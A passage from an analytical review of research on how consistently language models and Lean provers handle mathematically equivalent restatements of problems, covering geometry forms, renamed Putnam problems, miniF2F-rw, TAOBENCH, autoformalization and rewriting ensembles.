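| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 54 | 49 | 46.2 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 56 | 50 | 46.8 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 45 | 44 | 35 | 26.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37 | 31 | 32 | 17.8 | 26.8 |
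| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 | 21 | 23 | 12.0 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 27 | 28 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 | 22 | 20 | 8.9 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 14 | 13 | 4.4 | 10.1 |

Nine of the eleven models did best on problems stated in ordinary words (the Euclidean form), and eight did worst on the vector form. The largest gap was Claude Haiku's 14 points. It solved 25 problems in words but not in vectors, and only four in vectors but not in words. If the form made no difference, a split this uneven would be very unlikely. The difference between words and vectors was statistically significant for six of the models.

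The same pattern appears in the problems that a model solved in exactly two of the three forms. Across all eleven models, the failed form was vectors 97 times, coordinates 57 times and ordinary words 35 times.

However, the scores themselves are strange. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to all three forms on about 35% of the problems, which is a lot for school geometry. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from the same company, scored 21 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the problems stated in ordinary words. When a different prompt told Claude Haiku to convert each problem into ordinary words before solving it, its score rose from 60% to 94% even on the problems that were already in ordinary words.

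Something other than geometry must have lowered the original scores. The original prompt specified a strict output format, and any deviation counted as a wrong answer. Some reference answers could also be wrong, which would explain why a strong model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer. Jawandhia and colleagues reviewed 15–20% of the answers by hand to correct scoring errors, so they knew about part of the problem. The gap in scores between the word and vector versions may still be real, but its size is uncertain.

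### Same problem, longer calculation

The three forms have the same answer but require different calculations. Jawandhia and colleagues give the example of a right triangle's area. If the problem is stated in ordinary words, the model multiplies half the base by the height. If it is stated in vectors, the model has to do six subtractions to find two sides, then six multiplications and three subtractions to find their cross product (a vector whose length is twice the triangle's area). It then has to square three numbers and take a square root to find that length.

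That makes 19 operations, not counting a few additions. If a model gets each operation right 99% of the time, it will get all 19 right about 83% of the time. The resulting gap of about 16 points is similar to the largest one in the table. A model could therefore correctly identify the two problems as equivalent and still solve the vector version less often.

Jawandhia and colleagues controlled for the question's length and symbol density, and its form still made a significant difference for eight of the eleven models. But a short question can require a long calculation, so longer calculations could still explain the difference. They also noticed that models often write the correct vector formula and then make a sign error, which suggests trouble with the calculation. They acknowledge that they did not directly test the effect of the number of steps. A direct test would compare vector problems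 with problems in ordinary words that need equally long calculations.

The vector version still counts as a restatement, and knowing why an answer is wrong doesn't help someone who needs the right one. But a changed answer between the word and vector versions is weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording than a changed answer between "√x ≥ 0" and "0 ≤ √x", because the second rewording adds nothing to calculate.

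### Renamed and rewritten competition problems

The effect of wording is easier to isolate when the calculation stays the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs 677 GSM8K problems with versions that have different character names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) does something similar on a larger scale with the Putnam, a difficult competition for North American undergraduates. Its dataset, PutnamGAP, has five new versions of each of all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024.

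Four of the versions only rename the variables. One problem from 1938 asks for the best shape for a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones, and its solution uses r for the radius, h for the height and V for the volume. The renamed versions replace these with:

- **Helpful names:** "radius", "altitude" and "volume".
- **Unrelated words:** "monument", "daybreak" and "calendar".
- **Misleading names:** "perimeterlength", "depthvalue" and, for the volume, "surfacearea".
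- **Random letters:** "qzxwvtnp", "yrklsfhd" and "mnbvcxza".

In the fifth version, the buoy has one cone, half as tall as before, and the fixed surface area includes the flat bottom. The solution method is the same, but the best ratio of height to radius changes from about 0.89 to 1.55. Because the answer changes, this version is not a restatement in the sense used here, although the paper's title describes all the versions as mathematically equivalent. A model that solves the original but fails this version has not contradicted itself.

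Eighteen models tried every version. Seven of them show the range of results, in percent correct:

| Model | Original | Helpful names | Unrelated words | Misleading names | Random letters | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8 | 42.6 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 27.6 |
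| o4-mini | 41.5 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Average drop, all 18 models | | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

Renaming lowers accuracy by a few points at most, while rewriting lowers it by about ten. Part of the drop from rewriting comes from some problems becoming harder. A language model compared each original with its rewritten version, without seeing any results, and judged 487 of the rewritten problems harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the most damaging kind of renaming. This implies a drop of about 17 points on the other 514.

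Hao and colleagues also report how often a model fails on a new version of a problem after solving the original, which is the same idea as a flip. These rates are much higher than you would expect from the drops in accuracy. Of the problems they had solved before, the models failed on 30% with helpful names and 36% with random letters.

Most of this looks like chance. Average accuracy on the originals was 28%, so failing on 30% of the problems they had solved would by itself lower the models' accuracy by about 8.5 points. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points with helpful names, so the models must have solved almost as many new problems as they lost. With random letters, they lost about 10 points and gained about 7. Putnam problems are so hard that many successes are lucky, and a second attempt at the same problem would often fail too. About three quarters of the problems also ask for a proof,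 and the automatic grader rejected any proof with a gap, so one omitted step was enough to change the result.

The buoy problem illustrates how much chance can contribute. Its question uses no variable names, so the four renamed versions are identical word for word, and only their reference solutions differ. If a model solves one version and fails another, the names cannot be the reason.

The strongest models lose as many percentage points of accuracy from rewriting as the others do, and Hao and colleagues conclude that the weakness does not go away as models improve. But the stronger models lose a smaller share of their original accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19%, Claude Opus 4 lost 48% and GPT-4o lost more than half.

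A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, showed larger drops on a sample of 100 problems. It lost 3.5 points with helpful names, 11.8 with random letters and 23.7 on rewritten problems. The sample is too small to conclude that newer models are more sensitive, but the results give no sign that the problem has disappeared.

Evidence on model size is also limited. Thomas and Thomas cite *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) for the claim that larger models are not reliably more robust. That study used 19 problems and one answer per version, so chance could easily hide a moderate effect of size.

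### Familiar wording and memorized problems

Models may do better on canonical forms because those wordings are more common in their training data. If so, they should fail more often on restatements than on originals. They often do, as with Claude Haiku in FormInv and every model that Faghih and colleagues tested on GSM8K. But canonical forms may also be clearer, since people wrote and edited them, while a language model wrote the restatements.

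*MathAdv* (2026) avoids that objection because experts wrote its restatements by hand. Most models in this test still solved the original and failed the restatement more often than the reverse, although such cases were few.

For geometry, Jawandhia and colleagues suggest that models have seen fewer vector problems because schools teach vectors later. They call this speculative, since the companies do not publish their training data. The renamed Putnam problems provide some evidence that familiarity is not the whole explanation. Writing "radius" instead of r throughout a solution is unusual, but it lowered the models' scores by less than one point on average. Random letters are just as unfamiliar and lowered scores more, perhaps because they give no hint of what each variable stands for.

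Memorization is a narrower explanation, in which the model has seen the actual benchmark problem, perhaps with its answer. Hao and colleagues split their problems into 518 that were already in another public dataset and 533 that they had newly digitized. Renaming lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on the public problems and 1.8 on the newly digitized ones, and rewriting lowered it by 12.1 and 7.7 points. Memorization would explain the larger drops on the public problems, but they would also occur if those problems were easier, because models that solve more of the originals have more correct answers that can become wrong.

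Models have had less time to memorize problems from a recent competition. In *Magenta* (2026), a language model reworded the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, and a second AI system checked the rewordings. Rewording lowered the accuracy of K2-Horizon-375B from 90.0% to 86.7%, a drop of one problem, and that of a much smaller version from 80.0% to 70.0%, a drop of three.

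Much stranger changes sometimes have little effect on accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguises competition problems in 13 ways, for example by writing alternate lines backwards or defining "most" to mean "least". According to Hao and colleagues, it found the leading models largely resilient. This shows that the models don't need to be shown the familiar wording, but they may still rely on memorization, because a model that unscrambles the text can then recognize the original problem.

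### Ambiguous words and internal instability

Ambiguity is the easiest cause to fix and the easiest to identify in a single case, as with "modulus" or "just in case", but it is harder to show that it explains many flips. The misleading names in PutnamGAP are a rough test, because calling a volume "surfacearea" can cause this kind of confusion. They lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on average, slightly less than random letters did. Models evidently handle a misleading name fairly well when the problem defines it clearly.

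In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked inside language models for the cause of inconsistent answers. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and computes its answer from them. The researchers found that small format changes that preserve meaning can make these representations unstable, and that the answers then diverge. They conclude that form and meaning are entangled in the representations.

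Unstable internal representations locate the problem without fully explaining it. If a model without random sampling gives different answers to two restatements, its internal representations must have differed. The other explanations could still be correct, because familiar wording or an ambiguous word would also have to affect the answer through these representations.

Hao and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism for renamed problems: the model loses track of which name stands for which quantity. They compared each model's solutions to the original and renamed versions after translating the names back. When a model failed on the renamed version, its solution shared less vocabulary with its correct solution to the original. This fits their explanation, but a wrong solution would usually differ from a correct one whatever the cause.

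In their second, more informative experiment, they took problems that four models had solved in their original form but failed after renaming, and asked the renamed question again. Repeating the question alone produced a correct answer in about a quarter of cases. They also tried adding the opening of an expert's solution, or the opening of the model's own correct solution with the new names filled in. The expert's opening helped, since the model succeeded only with it in 90 cases and only without it in 28. The model's own opening made no clear difference.

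The expert's opening worked better than the model's own, apparently because it contained a useful idea for the proof. The model's opening already used the new names correctly, so it should have helped if the names were the main obstacle. This suggests that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the names. In a separate trial on 100 problems with random letters, asking o3 to change the names back to ordinary symbols raised its accuracy from 48% to 58%. The names may play some part, but with so few problems the improvement could be due to chance.

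## Equivalent statements in formal proof

Formal proof avoids two problems with the evidence so far. An English restatement can accidentally change the theorem, and a true-or-false answer can be right by luck. In Lean, researchers can give a computer-checked proof that two statements are equivalent. A model gets credit only for a proof that Lean accepts. If the model proves one statement much more often than the other, neither a faulty restatement nor a lucky guess can explain the difference.

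Chance still affects the results, so researchers run many attempts at each statement. An equivalent statement can also need a longer proof, as the vector versions of geometry problems needed longer calculations. This matters little when the restatement only reverses an equation, but a great deal when it rebuilds the natural numbers from scratch.

### Success invariance

Olejniczak and colleagues say a model has success invariance if it is equally likely to prove any two equivalent statements. Formally, s(T) = s(T′) whenever T and T′ are equivalent, where s(T) is the model's success rate on T. They count two statements as equivalent if Lean's tactics can turn each into the other.

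A model that never proves anything meets the definition of success invariance, because s = 0 for every statement. Like the same-answer rate, success invariance means little without a measure of how often the model succeeds.

Some provers are invariant by design to small changes to a statement. They produce one tactic at a time from the current proof state alone, so two statements that Lean turns into the same initial state give them identical input. The models in this study receive only the text of the statement, so even a change of notation can affect their output.

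Lean is strict about form, so it can reject a proof of a claim about n + 1 when the claim is restated with 1 + n. A model that has memorized the original proof may therefore have to adapt it to the restatement.

### Rewritten competition problems

To measure success invariance, Olejniczak and colleagues built miniF2F-rw from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mostly competition-style problems stated in Lean. GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 restatements of each problem and renamed the variables in a fifth of them. The team then removed restatements that made a problem easier or pointlessly complicated, for example by writing 0! for 1. Of more than 7,500 candidates, they kept 5,726, each with a Lean certificate of equivalence in both directions.

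One problem describes a finite set S that contains a natural number x exactly when x > 0 and x² + 4x + 4 < 20. The task is to prove that S has two elements (1 and 2). The restatement replaces the inequality with (x + 2)² < 20 and reverses the final equation to "2 = the size of S". The certificate shows that the original condition on S implies the new one and that the new conclusion implies the original one. Any proof of the restatement therefore gives a proof of the original.

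If the conclusion is a plain numerical fact, a certificate can still be written without using the restatement, as some of the equivalence proofs described earlier were. The researchers' own reading therefore remains important.

The certificates also suggest that the restatements add little work. Standard tactics handled the easy steps, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one of the models tested later, had up to eight attempts at each remaining step. It could therefore often convert between a restatement and the original itself. Using it here may also have favored it in the later test, because restatements it could not connect to the original were less likely to stay in the benchmark.

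The researchers made 64 attempts at every statement. The table gives pass@8 and pass@64, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 8 or 64 attempts succeeds. In the "restated" columns, all the attempts are at one randomly chosen restatement of each problem.

| Model | Half of miniF2F | Original, pass@8 | Restated, pass@8 | Original, pass@64 | Restated, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
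| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | validation | 78.4 | 71.1 | 79.5 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | test | 61.7 | 59.7 | 66.8 | 64.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | validation | 58.6 | 53.9 | 64.3 | 61.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | test | 52.9 | 49.5 | 59.0 | 56.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | validation | 57.7 | 51.6 | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | test | 51.7 | 47.4 | 57.8 | 55.2 |

All three models did worse on the restatements in both halves, by 2 to 7 points with eight attempts and by 2 to 4 points with 64. These drops are modest, but they measure only the average advantage of the original wording. A model could violate success invariance on every problem and show no drop if restatements helped as often as they hurt.

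Some restatements help a model find a proof. In experiments that spread attempts over several rewritten statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at some original statements but succeeded on 8 or even all 16 attempts at a restatement. The change from 0 of 64 to 16 of 16 is too large to be due to chance.

The published figures also set a lower limit on the number of affected problems. When the researchers chose the restatements at random 20,000 times, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score on the validation half had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, or 2.7 of the 244 problems. Each problem can add at most 0.25 to the variance, so at least about 26 problems must have restatements with different measured success rates. The true number is probably higher because few problems would contribute the maximum, although some of the variation comes from chance in the 64 attempts.

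### The validation half and the test half

Developers usually compare versions of a model on the validation half of a benchmark and keep the test half for the final score. The version that does best on the validation problems may be one that suits those particular wordings. Olejniczak and colleagues see a sign of this in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which lost 7.3 points on the validation half but only 2.0 on the test half.

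Going from 8 to 64 attempts raised the model's score by only 1.1 points on the original validation problems, compared with 4.2 on their restatements and 5.1 on the original test problems. The model needed no more than eight attempts for almost all the original validation problems it solved, as we would expect if it had already learned the proofs.

But when the same model reasoned at length before writing its proof, it lost about as much on both halves, with drops of 4.7 points on the validation half and 4.6 on the test half at one attempt per problem. Tuning to the benchmark may therefore explain the large drop without reasoning, but it does not explain why restatements are harder in general. The two Goedel models lost only slightly more on the validation half, where they also had more successes to lose.

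None of the three models tested with reasoning was fully invariant. They lost 2.8 to 4.7 points with one attempt and 0.6 to 2.0 points with 32.

Larger changes of wording give a similar but weaker result. In one of the 30 pairs in *MathAdv*, the original problem is to prove that all weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle, and the restatement is to prove that the smallest convex set containing the points is that triangle. In six pairs, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved the original but not the restatement, and it never did the reverse. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time, but it was also the most uneven among 14 systems. Six of the other systems had a split of four to two, which is no evidence that they do better on either wording.

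### Tao's definitions and Mathlib's

Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I* builds many basic objects from its own definitions instead of taking them from Mathlib. *TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang et al., 2026) uses 150 exercises from the companion to test whether provers can work with definitions they have not seen before. It states each exercise once with Tao's definitions, which the prompt includes, and once with Mathlib's.

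GPT-5.1 wrote the Mathlib versions, and reviewers who knew both Lean and the textbook's material checked them. The reviewers judged 108 pairs fully equivalent and 31 nearly equivalent, and corrected the remaining 11. The pairs have no Lean certificates, so the evidence of equivalence is weaker than in miniF2F-rw.

| Model | Attempts per exercise | Solved with Tao's definitions, of 150 | Solved with Mathlib's, of 150 | Drop in points |
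|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 74 | 109 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 62 | 104 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, no reasoning | 128 | 57 | 82 | 17 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 56 | 106 | 33 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 33 | 75 | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 78 | 97 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 71 | 105 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 69 | 91 | 15 |

The specialized provers in the first five rows lost an average of 26 points, compared with 17 for the three general-purpose models. GPT-5.1 solved more of Tao's versions with eight attempts than any specialized prover did with 128, although three of the five specialized provers scored higher than it did on Mathlib's versions. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

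The most striking pair consists of two versions of the theorem that if a property holds for n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

The two Lean statements look almost the same, except that Tao writes m++ for the number after m. However, they use different definitions. Tao's natural numbers are a new type, built from zero and the ++ operation. Addition is defined by repeating that operation, and m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some natural number a.

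One way to prove the theorem is by induction on a, using the facts that m + 0 = m and that m + (a++) = (m++) + a. Both are obvious to a person, but in Tao's version neither follows directly from the definition of addition, and each needs its own proof by induction. Mathlib contains such facts about its own natural numbers, along with tactics that apply them automatically.

The theorem is the same, but Tao's version takes more work to prove. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B may have interpreted the definitions correctly and still failed to re-prove the facts it needed.

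Taylor and colleagues also give an example in the other direction, the squeeze theorem, by which a function that lies between two others with the same limit also has that limit. Tao defines limits in the usual textbook way, with a small distance ε and a matching distance δ, while Mathlib uses a more abstract notion called a filter. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version twice in 128 attempts but never proved Mathlib's version. They suggest that the explicit definition suits this model better, but two successes are too few to show that.

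### Why Tao's versions are harder

The gap grows with the number of special definitions an exercise needs. On the 35 exercises that need none, the provers solved an average of 67% of Tao's versions and 68% of Mathlib's. On the 34 that need ten or more, they solved 6% of Tao's versions and 53% of Mathlib's. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers cannot reason well with unfamiliar definitions.

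However, exercises with more new definitions also have longer prompts and fewer ready-made facts about their objects, so the breakdown by number of definitions cannot separate these explanations.

To see whether the definitions help, Taylor and colleagues removed them from the prompt. Every prover did worse. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell from 74 solved exercises to 46, and Kimina-Prover-8B from 33 to 30. This result does not support Taylor and colleagues' claim that local definitions "can be actively harmful". It does not rule out an effect of prompt length either, because removing the definitions also removes information that the proof needs. Adding irrelevant definitions of the same length to the Mathlib versions would test the effect of length directly. Adding proved facts about Tao's objects to the prompt would show how much the missing facts matter.

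The results by chapter are more revealing. These totals come from the published counts, with the five specialized rows averaged:

| Chapters | Exercises | Specialized provers, Tao | Specialized provers, Mathlib | GPT-5.1, Tao | GPT-5.1, Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 64 | 16.6 | 48.8 | 41 | 51 |
| Natural numbers and series | 8 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 3 |
| The other seven chapters | 78 | 39.8 | 41.4 | 37 | 43 |

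Set theory accounts for 83% of the specialized provers' 26-point average gap. According to Taylor and colleagues, this is the chapter where Tao's objects differ most from Mathlib's. The eight exercises on natural numbers and series account for most of the rest, and on the other 78 exercises, the average difference is less than two exercises. The gap therefore does not reflect a general weakness across analysis.

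GPT-5.1's results on that chapter help separate the explanations. With the same definitions, prompt length and missing facts, it proved 41 of the 64 exercises in eight attempts, while the best specialized prover proved 25 in 128 attempts. Most of the exercises were therefore provable under these conditions, and the specialized provers' training on Mathlib seems to have prepared them poorly for a different set theory. The missing facts probably explain some of GPT-5.1's own gap of ten exercises.

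Larger model size also helped, mainly on the unfamiliar versions. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 18 more of Tao's versions than the 8B model but only three more of Mathlib's.

### Translating reworded theorems into Lean

In these tests, the model receives a statement already written in Lean. A theorem stated in English has to be translated into Lean first, and changing the English wording can change the translation. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Surface Sensitivity in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, tested this with 60 fixed rules for rewording a theorem. For example, the rules change "if P then Q" to "whenever P, Q", "Prove that" to "We show that", or "abelian group" to "commutative group". They leave formulas unchanged, and a textbook reference supports each rule.

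The team applied the rules to 185 university-level theorems from ProofNet# and 244 problems from miniF2F. Four OpenAI models and three smaller open models translated the original and reworded versions. BEq+, the equivalence checker described earlier, then compared the translations. The two translations were equivalent in 19% to 56% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset.

Random sampling does not explain the differences, because the OpenAI models gave identical output every time the team repeated a request. But the rate understates how consistent the models are, because a pair counts as inconsistent if either translation fails to compile (that is, if Lean rejects it as badly formed). A model that wrote the same broken code for both wordings would therefore count as inconsistent.

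For each model and dataset, 70% to 87% of the non-equivalent results involved a name that Lean didn't recognize, a syntax error, or code that Lean could read but not interpret. For example, given "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple", where G is a group and |G| is its size, the o1 model correctly used Mathlib's name IsSimpleGroup. When the wording changed to "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple", it wrote SimpleGroup, which does not exist, although it had evidently interpreted the theorem correctly both times.

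Made-up names were the most common error on ProofNet#, whose theorems need many concepts from Mathlib, while syntax errors and uninterpretable code were more common on miniF2F.

Some failures depended on a single kind of rewording. Kimina-Autoformalizer, one of the open models, produced equivalent translations for 55% to 91% of pairs under every rule that changed only the framing or added padding. Under the three rules that rephrased conditions, it did so for none of the 74 pairs. A failure this consistent probably has one specific cause, such as repeatedly writing code in a form that Lean rejects.

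### Errors of code and errors of meaning

Failures to compile should be counted separately from translations that compile but state a different theorem. Lean reports a nonexistent name such as SimpleGroup at once, and the user or the model can try again. It gives no warning when a translation states a different theorem, so a prover may go on to prove the wrong one. Looking up names in Mathlib can fix a nonexistent name but won't correct a misunderstood theorem.

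Errors of meaning can be hard to judge, as an example from Feng and colleagues shows. The theorem is that for n > 1, the numbers 0 to n − 1 do not form a group under multiplication modulo n. The o3 model translated the original statement as "no group structure exists on these numbers". When the opening was changed from "Prove that" to "We show that", the model instead wrote that some element a has no b with ab = 1.

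The original translation is false, although Feng and colleagues count it as correct and the later one as too weak. It does not specify the group operation, and the same numbers form a group under addition. The later translation is true because 0 has no multiplicative inverse, and it is closer to the English. The original translation passed because it matched the benchmark's reference statement, which suggests that the reference has the same mistake.

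The two statements in a third pair were equivalent, but BEq+ could not prove it. The o4-mini model expressed "infinitely many solutions" as an infinite set in one and as an endless list without repeats in the other.

Feng and colleagues report that all 602 pairs in which both translations compiled were equivalent, and conclude that rewording affects the code and not the meaning. That conclusion is doubtful because their published compile rates, from 11% to 24%, are the same, apart from rounding, as the rates at which translations matched the reference. They are also too low to be compile rates. GPT-5.4 produced equivalent translations for about half of the ProofNet# pairs, yet both translations supposedly compiled in only 9.7% of them. The 602 pairs are probably those in which both translations matched the reference, and two statements that match the same reference will normally match each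 other. It is still unknown how often rewording changes the meaning of code that compiles.

Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, had seven models translate theorems and their proofs into Lean, from the original text and from four paraphrases. They scored code and meaning separately, and counted a translation as correct only if Lean accepted the code and another language model judged both the statement and the proof faithful to the English. In a manual check, people agreed with the judge on 94 of 100 verdicts about statements and 90 of 100 about proofs.

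Paraphrasing raised some scores and lowered others. On 244 miniF2F problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 1.2% correct on the original text to 12.7% on one set of paraphrases. ProofBridge, a model trained for this task, fell from 21.3% to 17.6% on two of the sets. It was 4.1 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original text but behind it on all four sets of paraphrases. Each of these scores comes from one translation per problem, so chance accounts for part of the change. With eight translations per text from ProofBridge, the researchers still found a small but consistent effect of style.

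The tests also included changes that should alter the translation, such as replacing one number in the theorem. On miniF2F, ProofBridge used the new number in 79% of the translations that contained either the old or the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 23% and otherwise restored the original number. It may have recognized the problem or worked out what the number should be. Either way, a model that writes the theorem it expects can translate every restatement consistently without following the text closely.

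## Methods for making answers consistent

A method that makes a model's answers more consistent can also show what the model lacked. If a model fails on a vector problem but solves it after rewriting the problem in ordinary words, it could probably already do the geometry. But most of these methods also give the model more attempts, more room to write or more training, any of which could help by itself, so a fair comparison has to account for them.

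| Method | What it does | Extra cost | Changes the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert-then-solve | the model rewrites the problem in another form, then solves it | two passes per problem instead of one | no |
| Rewriting ensemble | splits a fixed number of proof attempts over equivalent statements | writing the statements, about one cent per problem | no |
| Voting | takes the most common answer across several forms | one answer per form, often 5 to 11, plus any rewriting | no |
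| Training on varied forms | adds altered problems to the training data | preparing the data and training once | yes |
| Training on agreement | rewards answers that match the model's other answers | training, with several sampled answers per problem | yes |

### Convert-then-solve

Jawandhia and colleagues tried this method on six of their eleven models. A new prompt told each model to restate coordinate and vector problems in ordinary words before solving them. The gains are in percentage points, compared with the original prompt:

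| Model | Vector accuracy with the new prompt | Gain on vectors | Gain on problems already in words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 52 | 37 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 88% | 53 | 46 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86% | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Jawandhia and colleagues emphasize Gemini's 52-point gain and conclude that the stronger models could already solve these problems but were sensitive to their form. Their claim that weak models did not benefit is true of Llama but not of Qwen 2.5 7B, which they also class as weak and which gained the most of any model.

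We can learn little about conversion from Llama's result, because Llama cannot solve most of the problems in any form. At best, conversion turns a vector problem into a problem in words, and Llama solves only about a fifth of those, so even a perfect conversion could not have raised its vector score much above 23%.

For the other five models, conversion cannot explain most of the gain, because accuracy also rose sharply on problems that needed no conversion. The last column gives a rough estimate of how much conversion added, at most 16 points. The estimate could be too low for Gemini and Claude Haiku, whose scores on problems stated in words had little room to rise. Qwen 2.5 7B had room to improve in both forms, and its nine-point gap between words and vectors disappeared, so conversion probably helped.

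Some of the reported scores also contradict the paper's definitions. With the new prompt, Claude Haiku has an all-forms-correct rate of 91.8% but a same-answer rate of only 74.1%, although the second rate can't be lower than the first under those definitions. The scores for four other models have the same problem. Perhaps the program compared answers as text when checking whether they were the same but by value when checking whether they were correct, so "1/2" and "0.5" were both correct but not the same. If the scoring of correct answers also became more lenient, part of the gain came from the scoring rather than the models.

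Converting a problem to another form can also involve much of the original calculation. For example, a model must calculate a triangle's side lengths before it can use them to replace the given corner coordinates. A useful control would give the model two passes but ask it to restate the problem without changing its form.

Rewriting problems does not help by itself. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) tested eight models on reformulated problems. Picking the best reformulation of each problem after scoring the answers raised accuracy to between 80.0% and 86.4%. These figures are an upper limit on what choosing the wording could achieve, because the choice required the answer key. Blind rewriting lowered accuracy by 5.6%, and random rewriting changed it by only 0.8%.

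### Rewriting ensembles

For formal proofs, nobody has to know in advance which wording works best. A prover can try several equivalent statements, and Lean will recognize a correct proof of any of them. Olejniczak and colleagues call this a rewriting ensemble. With a budget of N attempts and K equivalent statements, the prover makes N/K attempts at each one. If its success rates on the statements are s₁ to s_K and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one proof is:

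1 − (1 − s₁)^(N/K) × … × (1 − s_K)^(N/K)

Suppose there are two statements and eight attempts. The prover can make all eight attempts at one statement, chosen at random, or four at each:

| Success rates on the two statements | Eight attempts at one, chosen at random | Four attempts at each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% and 30% | 76% | 84% |
| 0% and 40% | 49% | 87% |

Splitting the attempts between the two statements makes no difference when their success rates are equal, and it helps more the further apart the rates are. Let a and b be the probabilities that four attempts all fail on the first statement and on the second. Splitting fails with probability ab, while using all the attempts on one statement chosen at random fails with probability (a² + b²)/2. Splitting therefore reduces the probability of failure by (a − b)²/2, which is zero when a = b.

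Olejniczak and colleagues prove that, in general, spreading a fixed number of attempts over more equivalent statements never lowers the expected chance of success. The proof assumes that no wording is known beforehand to have an advantage, but the original wording often has one, as the tests on rewritten competition problems showed. If the original is the statement with the 40% success rate, at least one of eight attempts at it succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 87% when the attempts are split between statements.

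A program rewrites the original statement by applying Mathlib theorems that equate two expressions without any conditions. It keeps the original and the seven rewrites whose text has the highest average probability under the prover. GPT-5.4 turns Lean's internal version of each rewrite into an ordinary statement. Lean then converts any successful proof into a proof of the original and checks it, so a faulty rewrite can waste attempts but cannot produce a false success.

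The main test of the method used Ineq-Comp, a collection of 75 olympiad-level inequalities and 150 transformed versions. For example, one transformation turns f(x) > g(x) into f(x) + f(y) > g(x) + g(y). The new inequality is not a restatement, but it follows from the old one in a line. The table gives the percentage of problems proved with 64 attempts:

| Problems | Prover | Wording as given | Ensemble |
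|---|---|---|---|
| Ineq-Comp, transformed | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 37.3 | 45.5 |
| Ineq-Comp, original | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
| ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| miniF2F, validation half | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 79.5 | 81.5 |
| miniF2F, test half | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| miniF2F, test half | Goedel-Prover-DPO | 59.0 | 57.1 |
| miniF2F, validation half | Goedel-Prover-SFT | 64.8 | 63.6 |
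| miniF2F, test half | Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.8 | 57.6 |

The rise from 37.3% to 45.5% is about 12 more problems out of 150, while the loss on the original inequalities is one or two problems out of 75. This fits the numerical example. A transformed inequality is an unusual statement, so its given wording has no special advantage and the prover loses little by trying others. On standard problems, the given wording already suits the prover, and each attempt at a rewrite leaves one fewer attempt at that wording.

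Spreading attempts over several restatements helps more when the starting wording is arbitrary. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 64.8% of the problems in the test half of miniF2F when it made all 64 attempts at one random restatement, and 68.8% when it spread them over eight.

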